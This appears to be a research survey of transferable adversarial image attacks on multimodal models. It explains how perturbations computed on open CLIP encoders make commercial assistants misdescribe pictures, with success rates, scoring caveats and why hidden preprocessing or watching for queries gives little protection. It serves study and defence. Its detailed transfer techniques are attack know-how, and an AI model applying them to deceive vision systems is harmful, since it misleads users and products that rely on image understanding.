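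Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in these tests, contains 150,528 values. Suppose one unit in an encoder adds them all up with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If random noise moves each value up or down by 16 steps, most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker instead raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one by the same amount, the changes add up and the sum moves about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528). Real encoders are more complicated than a sum, but an attacker can use their gradients to work out which way to move each value.

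Without using the closed model, the attacker starts from the unmodified picture, moves each pixel value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) gives two conditions for successful transfer. First, the perturbation must alter the vectors that the closed model's vision encoder outputs, even though the attacker calculated it on a different encoder. Second, the altered vectors must still change the answer after passing through the projector and the language model.

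### From Bard to O-Attack

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, soon after the chatbot gained image input. The first altered images to change the vectors that open vision encoders produced, and the second altered them to change the text descriptions that open multimodal models generated. The project page, *Attack Bard* (2023), gives success rates of 22% for the first attack and 10% for the second. A wrong description counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the model report a chosen target. The results were an early sign that an attacker could ignore the language model and concentrate on the encoder.

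The Bard attack also used a search method that favours "flat" solutions, which are perturbations that still work if the surrogate changes slightly. This helps the attack transfer because the closed model is, in effect, a surrogate that has changed in unknown ways.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, first studied why attacks of this kind failed. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and had little recognisable structure. Closed models often detected something odd but could not identify it. When earlier attacks failed, 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's replies were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's.

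M-Attack compares a different random crop of the picture with the target at each step. A perturbation that works only on the complete picture scores badly on the crops, so the search favours perturbations that place recognisable parts of the target in many places. Most crops include the middle of the picture, where the target's main content builds up, while more varied detail appears near the edges.

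When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead of crops, the altered image came closest to the target on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on closed models. The search had overfitted to peculiarities of the surrogates that other models don't share. An attacker therefore can't judge an image by its surrogate score alone.

M-Attack also used three CLIP encoders with different patch sizes and training data. Encoders with small patches contributed fine detail, and those with larger patches preserved the overall structure. Using several surrogates, which researchers had proposed in 2016, made overfitting harder because a perturbation had to work on all three.

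*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) reports that two overlapping crops of an image often called for almost unrelated changes to the pixels they shared. The encoders cut each crop into patches on a fixed grid, so even a tiny shift puts different pixels into every patch. The paper's improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops before each change. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' errors, the variance after averaging K crops is at most σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K. With ten crops, this bound is a tenth of the original variance if the errors are uncorrelated and 28% if their average correlation is 0.2.

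M-Attack-V2 also replaced drastic crops of the target image with a small set of images similar to the target. Unlike a crop of the source, which gives another view of the picture the attacker is changing, a crop of the target changes the attack's goal. Together with a different choice of surrogates, these changes raised the success rate against GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%, so the method is not limited to older models.

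*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which added patch-level features. Earlier attacks compared a single summary vector for each picture, but encoders of this type also produce a vector for every patch. FOA-Attack groups the patch vectors into clusters and pairs the altered picture's clusters with the target's so that the total distance is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. Suppose cluster A is 0.1 from the target's goose and 0.6 from its water, while cluster B is 0.5 from the goose and 0.2 from the water. Pairing A with the goose and B with the water gives a total distance of 0.3, and the reverse gives 1.1, so the attack pushes A towards the goose and B towards the water. It also adjusts each surrogate's weight during the search.

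Patch-level comparison probably helps because language models tend to receive information about many parts of an image. In the extended version of the method by Jia, Qin and colleagues, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 69.2% when the researchers removed this comparison. Their version also lets the search ignore clusters with no good match, such as a patch of background, which raised the success rate by about four percentage points.

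An encoder processes an image in a series of layers, and CLIP's training aligns images with captions only at the end. Earlier attacks therefore compared vectors from the final layer. O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues published in September 2026, instead averages the similarity over a group of late layers. It also uses captions, moving the image towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the source. During the search, it randomly disables parts of the surrogates so that the perturbation can't depend on any one part.

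In simplified form, the attack maximises an objective equal to the mean similarity minus a penalty proportional to the variance across surrogates and crops. If one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates and another scores 0.7 on each, both average 0.7, but the second scores higher on the objective because its variance is zero rather than 0.08. The penalty helps because a change that affects all three surrogates is more likely to affect an unknown fourth encoder.

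Using the same three CLIP encoders as surrogates, O-Attack succeeded on an average of 77% of images across ten commercial models, compared with 36% for M-Attack and 44% for FOA-Attack. On six of those models, removing the captions reduced O-Attack's average from 81% to 64%. With a single surrogate it reached 60%, while FOA-Attack reached 46% with three, which suggests that how an attacker uses each surrogate can matter more than how many there are.

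These refinements make attacks more reliable, but older methods can exploit the same weakness without them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues deliberately used a basic attack on a group of CLIP encoders, and it misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 in the directions they chose.

### What the models have in common

One explanation is that encoders learn similar things because they train on similar data for similar purposes. Many train on large collections of captioned web images, and all of them need to distinguish the objects that people write about. A change that makes one encoder represent a boat as sheep may therefore have the same effect on another.

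Experiments on open models support part of this explanation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) replaced the vision encoder of an open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and kept its language model and projector. Some of the encoders had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Images made on ordinary CLIP almost never misled the systems with these hardened encoders, but images made on one hardened encoder transferred more readily to the others.

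The weak transfer from ordinary CLIP is partly unsurprising, because hardened encoders are trained to resist small changes and the changes here were limited to 4/255. The stronger transfer among hardened encoders is more informative, because it suggests that encoders trained to behave similarly also develop similar weaknesses. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that transfer depended largely on the vision encoder. Attacks seldom transferred between different groups of encoders, even when the systems used the same language model. Both experiments tested attacks meant to cause any wrong answer, so they don't show how well attacks meant to produce a specific answer transfer.

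Another explanation is that encoders arrange pictures in a similar way internally, even if their individual numbers differ. Nie and colleagues tested this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives the same images to two networks and compares how the resulting vectors relate to one another. It ignores rotation and scale. Two maps of the same cities would score 1, the maximum, even if one were sideways and twice as large. If X and Y contain the two networks' vectors, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, then

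CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each network produced only one number per image, CKA would be the square of their ordinary correlation.

O-Attack uses several late layers because of findings from a test on 1,000 captioned pictures. The researchers examined the last five layers of two CLIP encoders and two open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Neighbouring late layers of the same encoder could have similarity scores above 0.9. Image and text vectors matched across a block of late layers, sometimes better than at the final layer. The similarity between a surrogate and its intended victim also peaked before the final layer in some pairs, including the larger CLIP encoder and InternVL-3.5.

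The comparison covered only open models, because CKA requires a model's internal vectors. The claim that closed models have a similar geometry is therefore an inference from the attack's success on them. The sample was also small and somewhat favourable to finding similarity, since LLaVA-v1.6 itself uses a CLIP encoder.

Similar geometry also doesn't guarantee transfer. CKA measured how networks arrange ordinary photographs, while an attack depends on how they respond to unusual changes in pixels. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the two can differ even within one encoder, where nearly identical crops produced similar vectors but almost unrelated gradients. Nie and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that CKA alone doesn't establish that an attack will work on a particular target model.

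A simpler explanation is that the perturbation contains a faint picture of the target. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, they saw contours and objects related to the target, while some older attacks produced more fragmented patterns. Some models mentioned both the original image and the target. For example, Gemini 3.1 described a picture of a toy fire engine, altered to look like geese on water, as "a duck superimposed over a colorful, toy-like structure". Other models called attacked images surreal or distorted.

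This would explain much of the transfer even if the encoders share no hidden flaw. A system that is good at recognising geese may pick up faint traces of geese that people overlook. This explanation also fits Li and colleagues' finding that perturbations without recognisable structure tended to fail. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a model should not normally describe a faint goose instead of the plainly visible fire engine beneath it.

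### Different encoders attend to different regions

Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that encoders differ in which parts of a picture they rely on. They ranked the patches of each image by importance to each encoder and took the top fifth. For each pair of encoders, they then divided the number of patches in both top fifths by the number in at least one. The table gives this overlap and the correlation between the full rankings.

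| Comparison | Overlap of the top fifth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and caption-related regions | 0.223 | 0.325 |

SigLIP is a Google encoder also trained on captioned images, and CLIP-L and CLIP-B are a larger and a smaller version of CLIP. Two random selections of a fifth of the patches would share about 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, an overlap of 0.11. Most of the measured overlaps are therefore close to chance. LLaVA's overlap was higher with the regions most relevant to a written description of the picture, but still modest.

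*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) illustrates the same disagreement with attention maps from ten encoders for one image. The paper argues that attacks waste effort by concentrating on regions that matter to the surrogate but not to the victim.

This evidence counts against the simple view that all encoders process images in the same way, and it helps explain why attacks crafted on a single surrogate often fail. It is weaker evidence against transfer in general. The LLaVA model in the comparison uses a version of CLIP-L as its encoder, yet its importance map overlapped with CLIP-L's no more than chance would predict. Importance maps can therefore differ even when the encoders are nearly the same, perhaps because the language model uses only some of the encoder's output.

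An attack that changes the whole picture also doesn't need encoders to focus on the same regions. One encoder may focus on a face and another on the background, but both receive altered pixels. M-Attack's random crops help by spreading the target's content across the image.

Attackers can also look for image regions that matter to more than one model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered parts of a picture, saw how an open multimodal model's descriptions changed, and concentrated the perturbation where the model seemed most susceptible. Their surrogates included encoders trained in different ways. They reached success rates of up to 93% without sending any trial images to the closed target model.

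### Why hidden preprocessing protects little

A perturbation calculated on an open model can survive a closed model's secret resizing and filtering steps. Unlike image-scaling attacks, transfer attacks don't rely on one particular filter, and attackers can prepare for an unknown pipeline by averaging over many plausible ones.

Jia, Qin and colleagues did this in October 2026. At each step, their attack makes several copies of the altered picture, varies their brightness and color balance, and averages the gradients from all the copies before changing the picture. This favors perturbations that work across a range of brightness levels over those that work at only one.

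Removing the brightness and colour changes reduced the attack's average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest drop from removing any component. The researchers used 100 pairs of images for each model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but a drop this large is unlikely to be.

Much of the gain seems to come from varying the copies, which prevents the perturbation from relying on quirks of the surrogate models. An older technique called Admix, which varies the copies by mixing in other images, reached 81.8%. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the attackers guessed the vendors' preprocessing correctly.

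The researchers also passed the finished images through six filters that a pipeline might use, including JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and a network trained to remove perturbations. The attacks' average success rate fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. JPEG compression reduced it only to 80.3%, while the most effective filter, a purification network called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%. A hidden filter could therefore stop some attacks, but relying on one would be unwise.

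The effect of resizing is less certain, because Jia, Qin and colleagues used source images of only 224 × 224 pixels. Under the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, a picture of that size doesn't shrink. Claude would divide it into 64 visual tokens and GPT-6 Astra into 49 patches. The results therefore show that hidden processing failed to protect the models from small pictures, but not how well a perturbation survives when the pipeline reduces a 4K screenshot to a seventh of its pixels. An attacker could avoid resizing by sending a small picture, unless the product controls the size, as it does when it takes its own screenshots.

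### Does transfer reveal a CLIP-like encoder?

Images made on CLIP also mislead models with other encoders, so their success against a closed model doesn't show that the model uses CLIP or something close to it. O-Attack used only versions of CLIP as its three surrogates, but it succeeded with 71.4% of images on Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder. The rate was 95.5% on LLaVA-v1.6, which does use CLIP.

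O-Attack succeeded with 95.5% of images on LLaVA-v1.6, which has a CLIP encoder, and with 71.4% on Gemma 3, whose encoder is descended from SigLIP. Suppose an auditor thinks a closed model is equally likely to have either kind of encoder. If these rates are typical, one successful attack raises the probability of CLIP from 50% to only 57%, since 95.5 / (95.5 + 71.4) = 0.57. A success rate over many images is more informative, but it also depends on the rest of the system. Qwen3-VL's encoder is also descended from SigLIP, but O-Attack succeeded on it with 88.3% of images, which is closer to the rate for LLaVA-v1.6 than to the rate for Gemma 3.

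SigLIP might still count as CLIP-like, because it learns to match images with captions. But *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports effective transfer to open models that use Apple's AIMv2 encoders, which learn by predicting image patches and pieces of text in sequence. Transfer therefore doesn't identify the training objective either. If "CLIP-like" means only that an encoder represents some pictures much as CLIP does, the claim is almost impossible to refute and doesn't help an outsider infer the design.

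Jia, Qin and colleagues combined five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. When their images mislead Claude or Gemini, the result also doesn't show which surrogate was responsible.

A failed attack is just as hard to interpret. With the same three surrogates, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 with 29.1% of images and O-Attack with 77.2%. Someone who had tried only M-Attack might have concluded that GPT-5.4 represents images very differently from CLIP, but a better search was enough to raise the success rate.

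Successful transfer shows that an attacker can find a usable substitute without knowing what is inside the closed model, so keeping the encoder's weights secret doesn't remove the danger. Testing the same images on more models of known design would clarify what transfer reveals about the encoder. Gemma 4 12B would be useful to test because it has no separate vision encoder, but it was not among the 24 models in the main O-Attack tests. If images made on CLIP misled Gemma as often as they mislead LLaVA, transfer would not even be evidence that a closed model has a vision encoder.

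## How often do such images fool commercial models?

Across ten recent commercial models, O-Attack made the model describe the attacker's picture instead of the user's for 77.1% of test images on average. This attack success rate is the share of test images that produce the result the attacker wanted under a stated scoring rule. The rule matters a great deal because a free-text answer can match the attacker's goal only in part, and researchers have to decide how close a match counts as success.

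Nie and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial images as sources and 1,000 everyday scenes from COCO, a standard photo collection, as targets. They altered each source towards its target and asked the commercial model to describe both the altered source and the untouched target. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success.

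The judge's instructions define a similarity score of 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme. If the target shows people riding an elephant through a river, an answer about people on an elephant in a jungle would probably pass even if it didn't mention water. The average similarity across all images was 0.65, so a typical answer describes the right subject but gets some details wrong.

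The judge seems to have rarely passed unrelated descriptions, which would have inflated the success rate. Under the same rule and perturbation budget, two older attacks, AnyAttack and COA, succeeded on only 2.1% and 0.6% of images.

### Which of the ten models are closed?

All ten models are commercial products, but not all are closed. Nie and colleagues describe four as open-weight and do not classify MiniMax M3 or Step 3.7.

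| Model | Weights | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 or 4.1 Fast | Closed | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Open | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | Open | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | Open | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | Not stated | 23.9% | 64.6% |
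| Step 3.7 Flash | Not stated | 17.0% | 70.6% |

O-Attack's average success rate was higher on the four closed models (81.4%) than on the four open ones (77.5%). All ten models, including the open ones, were black boxes to the attackers, because they computed every image on versions of CLIP and sent it to the models through a web service.

The version names in the results should be read with caution. "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" were, according to the appendix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not their vendors' most capable models. The main results give Grok's version as 4.3, but the appendix gives it as 4.1 Fast. O-Attack's rates also varied widely across 14 models outside the ten, from 95.5% on LLaVA-v1.6 to 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, so an average is a poor guide to any particular product.

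### Smaller changes, direct questions and longer reasoning

O-Attack's main result uses a perturbation budget of 16/255. On six of the models, the average success rate was 81.4% at that budget, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Between the largest and smallest budgets, the rate fell most for Kimi K2.5, from 79.7% to 25%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 77.2% to 52%. The results at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from about 100 images rather than 1,000. The exact size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but the attack clearly still works at half the budget.

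Nie and colleagues also asked the six models specific questions about 300 photographs from VQA v2.0, a standard set of pictures with questions and short human answers. O-Attack reduced average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. Accuracy before the attack was surprisingly low (45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), probably because the scoring penalises correct replies worded differently from the short reference answers. The drop is more informative than either average alone.

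M-Attack, the 2025 method, reduced accuracy to 29.3% in the same test, although it had made these models describe its target in only about 40% of cases. An image that fails to make a model describe the attacker's target can therefore still prevent it from identifying what the image shows. Nie and colleagues did not include random noise of the same strength in this test, so some of the loss may have come from degraded picture quality.

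More reasoning did not reliably protect GPT-5.5. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images when the model answered without reasoning and on 70% at high reasoning effort. These figures are again round, so the test may have used about 100 images, in which case the six-point difference could be chance. Even so, the result gives no evidence that a model is more likely to notice the deception if it reasons for longer. This makes sense if the misleading content enters through the vision pipeline, because the model then reasons from a picture it has already misread.

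### Does it help to question the target first?

An attacker can also study the target model before attacking it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested two forms of their attack, VISTA, which query different models to find the most susceptible parts of an image. VISTA-Proxy queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and sends nothing to the commercial target until the final test. VISTA-Victim queries the target itself 121 times per image, at an estimated cost of 15 to 21 US cents.

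In the first two columns of results below, any similarity score of at least 0.3 counts as a success. The other columns show the results for VISTA-Victim under stricter rules.

| Target | Without queries, 0.3 | With queries, 0.3 | With queries, 0.5 | With queries, 0.7 | With queries, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
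| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Querying the target model added only four to six percentage points to the success rate. With 100 pairs of images per model, the margins of error overlap, so the advantage could be even smaller. Vendors therefore can't rely on catching attackers by watching for suspicious series of requests, because an attacker can do nearly as well without making any.

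VISTA's largest claimed advantage, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also its least certain. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of images, compared with VISTA's 64% and 70%. Two other groups measured M-Attack at about 43% on the same model, even though they used the stricter 0.5 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the 9% result runs from 4.8% to 16.2%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The groups used different surrogates, images and prompts, and one of them may have run a weaker form of M-Attack. At the 0.5 threshold, VISTA-Victim's success rate on Claude was 31%, lower than the other groups' results for the older M-Attack.

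Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of their images by hand through the ordinary web pages of the three services and report 92% success overall, compared with a 79% average for the same attack in the main test. They say they selected these images but don't explain how, so the 92% figure is evidence that the attack can work on the consumer products, but not of how often it would.

### From over 90% to 29%

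The title of M-Attack's paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models that were current in early 2025. In tests by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 29.1%. The difference does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models had become three times as hard to fool.

Part of the fall probably comes from stricter scoring. Nie and colleagues credit the 0.5 threshold to two attacks published after M-Attack, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say earlier work used 0.3. M-Attack's original figure may therefore rest on the looser 0.3 threshold. On GPT-5, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 cut VISTA-Victim's rate from 97% to 69%. If M-Attack's rate fell by the same proportion, 90% would become about 64%. By this rough estimate, the change in threshold would not explain the remaining fall from about 64% to 29%.

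Some newer models appear easier to fool than older ones. By the 0.3 rule, M-Attack succeeded on 67% of images with OpenAI's o3 and on 96% with the later GPT-5. Claude also seems to have become easier to fool, at least between two versions. In one of their original comparisons, Li and colleagues reported under 20% success on Claude 3.5, compared with 85% on GPT-4o. Later studies put M-Attack at about 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a success rule that was no looser and probably stricter. A model with better vision may detect faint traces of the target that its predecessor missed.

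### Newer models against older and newer attacks

The best evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who tested eleven commercial models with the same 1,000 pairs of images, the same judge and a threshold of 0.5. The table compares their attack with two earlier ones, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, all using the same surrogates and budget. MPCAttack is a 2026 method that combines surrogates trained in different ways.

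| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
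| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Only OpenAI's models show a clear gain in resistance, which appeared between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 after a slight decline. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8. Google's newest model in the table did slightly worse than its predecessors against all three attacks. The test cannot show whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on manipulated images, changed how it processes images, or made it more resistant as a side effect of an unrelated change.

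The newer attack reversed much of the drop in success rates, roughly doubling the rate of the older attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6. The study by Nie and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-5.4, where O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 35.0% for FOA-Attack and 46.5% for M-Attack-V2 within the same perturbation budget. A vendor that tests a new model only against last year's attacks will therefore overestimate how resistant it is.

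Researchers who publish attacks have an incentive to find settings that make their method look good. Jia and colleagues chose several of their settings by comparing results on the six earlier commercial models. In August 2026, they ran the finished attack on five newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer models are the fairer test, and the attack's success rate averaged 66.7% on them, compared with 75.0% on the earlier six.

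Results from the samples used to choose an attack's settings can also mislead. On 100 pairs of images, the attack's success rate averaged 85.5% on the six earlier models, more than ten points above its result on the full 1,000. The smaller sample was used to choose the settings and to measure the effects of each component and of filters such as JPEG compression. Comparisons within that sample can still be useful, but its absolute rates are probably too high.

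None of these results covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest is the 60% success rate that Zhao, Li and colleagues reported for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, about twice what Jia and colleagues measured for the same method on GPT-5.6. The newer model may be easier to fool, or the two groups' surrogates, images and scoring may differ. Without a common test, published rates can't show whether a model released this autumn is safer than the one it replaced.

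### How far to trust the judge

The judge compares two texts and is given no images. One of the texts is the commercial model's own description of the target. A vague reply such as "people outdoors" could match by luck, and if the model misdescribes the unaltered target, a successful attack could be recorded as a failure.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge, GPT-4o, against three people who rated 300 replies without knowing its verdicts. By majority vote, the people counted 77.7% of the replies as matches with the target, and the judge counted 79.3%. The two agreed on 93.7% of replies. Because both counted most replies as matches, they would agree on a fraction of about 0.777 × 0.793 + 0.223 × 0.207, or 0.66, by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.937 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.81, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

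The people's verdicts matched the 0.3 rule, which supports the judge. It also means the 0.5 rule that the other two groups used probably rejects some answers that a person would call a successful deception. A stricter rule gives a lower bound that is harder to dispute, but it is not necessarily more accurate. The check covered one attack at one threshold, and nobody asked the raters whether the wrong description would have mattered to a user.

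Small differences in the success threshold can affect the count. Nie and colleagues require a score above 0.5, while Jia and colleagues also accept exactly 0.5. If a judge tends to give round numbers, a fair number of images could score exactly 0.5. At the strictest thresholds that Nie and colleagues tried, up to 0.9, many models' success rates approached zero.

Keyword counts also indicate how complete the deception is. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assigned three keywords to each target. With VISTA-Proxy, GPT-5 mentioned or implied at least one of them for 88% of images, at least two for 35% and all three for 19%. With M-Attack, the figure for at least two keywords was 63%, so the ranking of the two attacks depends on the measure.

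The scoring also ignores any warning in a reply that the image looks wrong. Seed 2.0, for example, described a picture altered to look like a marina as a "distorted, glitched image" of narrow canal boats on calm water. The judge's instructions allow a high score for an answer with extra information, provided it does not contradict the description it is compared with, so such a reply can count as a success for the attacker. The warning might well make a human reader suspicious, but software that extracts only the word "boats" would discard it.

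### Small pictures and visible changes

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, like Jia and colleagues, used source images of only 224 × 224 pixels, or 0.6% of the pixels in a 4K screenshot. The source and target images show mostly animals, vehicles, people and street scenes. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about attacks on receipts, contracts or screenshots, where a deployer cares about exact words and numbers. Getting a model to misread one digit on an invoice is a different and perhaps harder task than getting it to describe a dog as sewing tools.

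At least for the everyday scenes, the attack did not depend on choosing source and target images that were already similar. Jia and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair with CLIP, and it averaged 0.475 for successful attacks on closed models and 0.466 for failed ones.

All three groups describe their changes as imperceptible or visually subtle, but they rely on distance measures and example pictures rather than on tests of whether people notice. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For ordinary images it is

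PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / r),

where r is the root-mean-square change to a pixel value, and a higher result means a smaller change. If every value moved by the full 16 steps, PSNR would be 24 decibels. VISTA's images average 30.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about eight steps. The distances that Nie and colleagues report for O-Attack work out at about 27 decibels, or eleven steps.

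Changes of this size are easy to miss in foliage or a crowd, but someone who looks closely may see a mottled texture in a clear sky or on a white page. Jia and colleagues also report structural similarity scores, which averaged 0.77 for the three examples they display (identical pictures score 1). These pictures would probably pass a quick glance, but "imperceptible" is too strong a word without evidence from viewers. The visibility of the changes hardly matters when no person looks at the image.

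### What a wrong description stands for

Almost all of these figures come from asking a model to describe an image in a sentence or two. The wording of that request seems to matter little. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four wordings on the same images, success rates changed by at most three percentage points per model. The question-answering test by Nie and colleagues shows that such images also degrade models' answers to questions.

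A wrong caption is still only a proxy for harm. It matters little if a shopping assistant calls a green bag blue, while a small error in reading a road sign could be serious and still score as a near miss. The damage depends on what the product does with the answer, and it can be considerable when the product's whole task is to recognise what an image shows, as in content moderation.

How often an image fools a commercial model depends as much on the attacker's aim as on the product. To make a model misdescribe a picture, the attacker only needs to move the picture's representation towards that of another ordinary picture. A jailbreak makes a model break its own rules, for instance by giving instructions for a crime, so a jailbreak image must change how the language model responds to a request it was trained to refuse. That response depends on the particular language model, its safety training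 and how the vision encoder connects to it, so different models have less in common.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine, Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models for universal image jailbreaks, single images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They found it very hard to make any image jailbreak transfer broadly. They had expected images to be at least as easy a route as an earlier attack on text models, in which strings of characters calculated on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

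Transfer partly succeeded only when two models started from identical weights and one received additional training or extra data. It failed when one model's projector had first been trained on its own and the other's had been trained together with the language model from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. They also suggested that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. Many pixel patterns can jailbreak one model, and the search may settle on a pattern that exploits that model's peculiarities. In a misdescription attack, the target picture limits this freedom because the perturbation has to resemble something that other models also recognise.

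This result covers only the models and methods of 2024, and failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Researchers have since tried to make image jailbreaks transfer better, but Nie and colleagues (2026) still describe attacks of this general kind as much less effective on unseen models. Other methods avoid the transfer problem by writing the harmful request into the picture as legible text. They rely on the model's ability to read, which all the leading models share, rather than on a calculated perturbation.

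### How often models misread ordinary images

Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so an attack success rate means little without their normal error rate for comparison. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested leading models on elementary tasks, some with images, and measured whether they answered correctly every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Models from several companies failed tasks that people find easy, such as identifying colours.

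A model's score drops quickly when it has to be right several times in a row. If it has a 97% chance of answering correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Real errors are not independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of picture, but the calculation shows how a small error rate adds up in a product that processes images all day.

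*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that test only vision, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people, such as reading text and following an object. The questions were filtered for ambiguity and their visual evidence was checked, so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect poor perception than a misunderstood question.

The right baseline depends on what the attack aims for. If any wrong answer counts as success, the baseline is the model's ordinary error rate on the same pictures, so the question-answering test needs its comparison with unaltered photographs. If the attack must produce one chosen description, the baseline is close to zero. A model may mistake a goose for a duck in an unaltered photograph, but it will almost never describe a motorboat as three sheep in a trailer. O-Attack's 77% is therefore far above what ordinary error could produce.

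A deployer who sees a single wrong answer in a normal product is probably seeing an ordinary model error, because deliberately altered images are rare. An attack can therefore go unnoticed if it causes a plausible error, such as mistaking one product for a similar one.

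## What harm can a misread image do in a product?

A misread image can lead a platform to publish a violent picture, a coding assistant to copy a password into public code, or a car to accelerate towards a truck. How easily an attacker can cause such harm depends largely on who supplies the image.

| What the product does | Who supplies the image | What an attacker gains | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
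| Moderates uploads | The attacker, as an ordinary user | Banned content stays online | Laboratory tests on closed models |
| Writes code or browses the web | A stranger, through a shared project or a web page | Secrets, a hidden way in, or control of the user's accounts | Demonstrations by researchers and security companies |
| Helps interpret medical images | The hospital, or sometimes the patient | A wrong finding | Research studies |
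| Steers a vehicle or robot | The machine's own camera | A wrong movement | Laboratory tests, mostly on open models |
| Answers questions about any image | Any user | Higher bills or slower service for others | Laboratory tests on open models |

### Moderation of uploaded images

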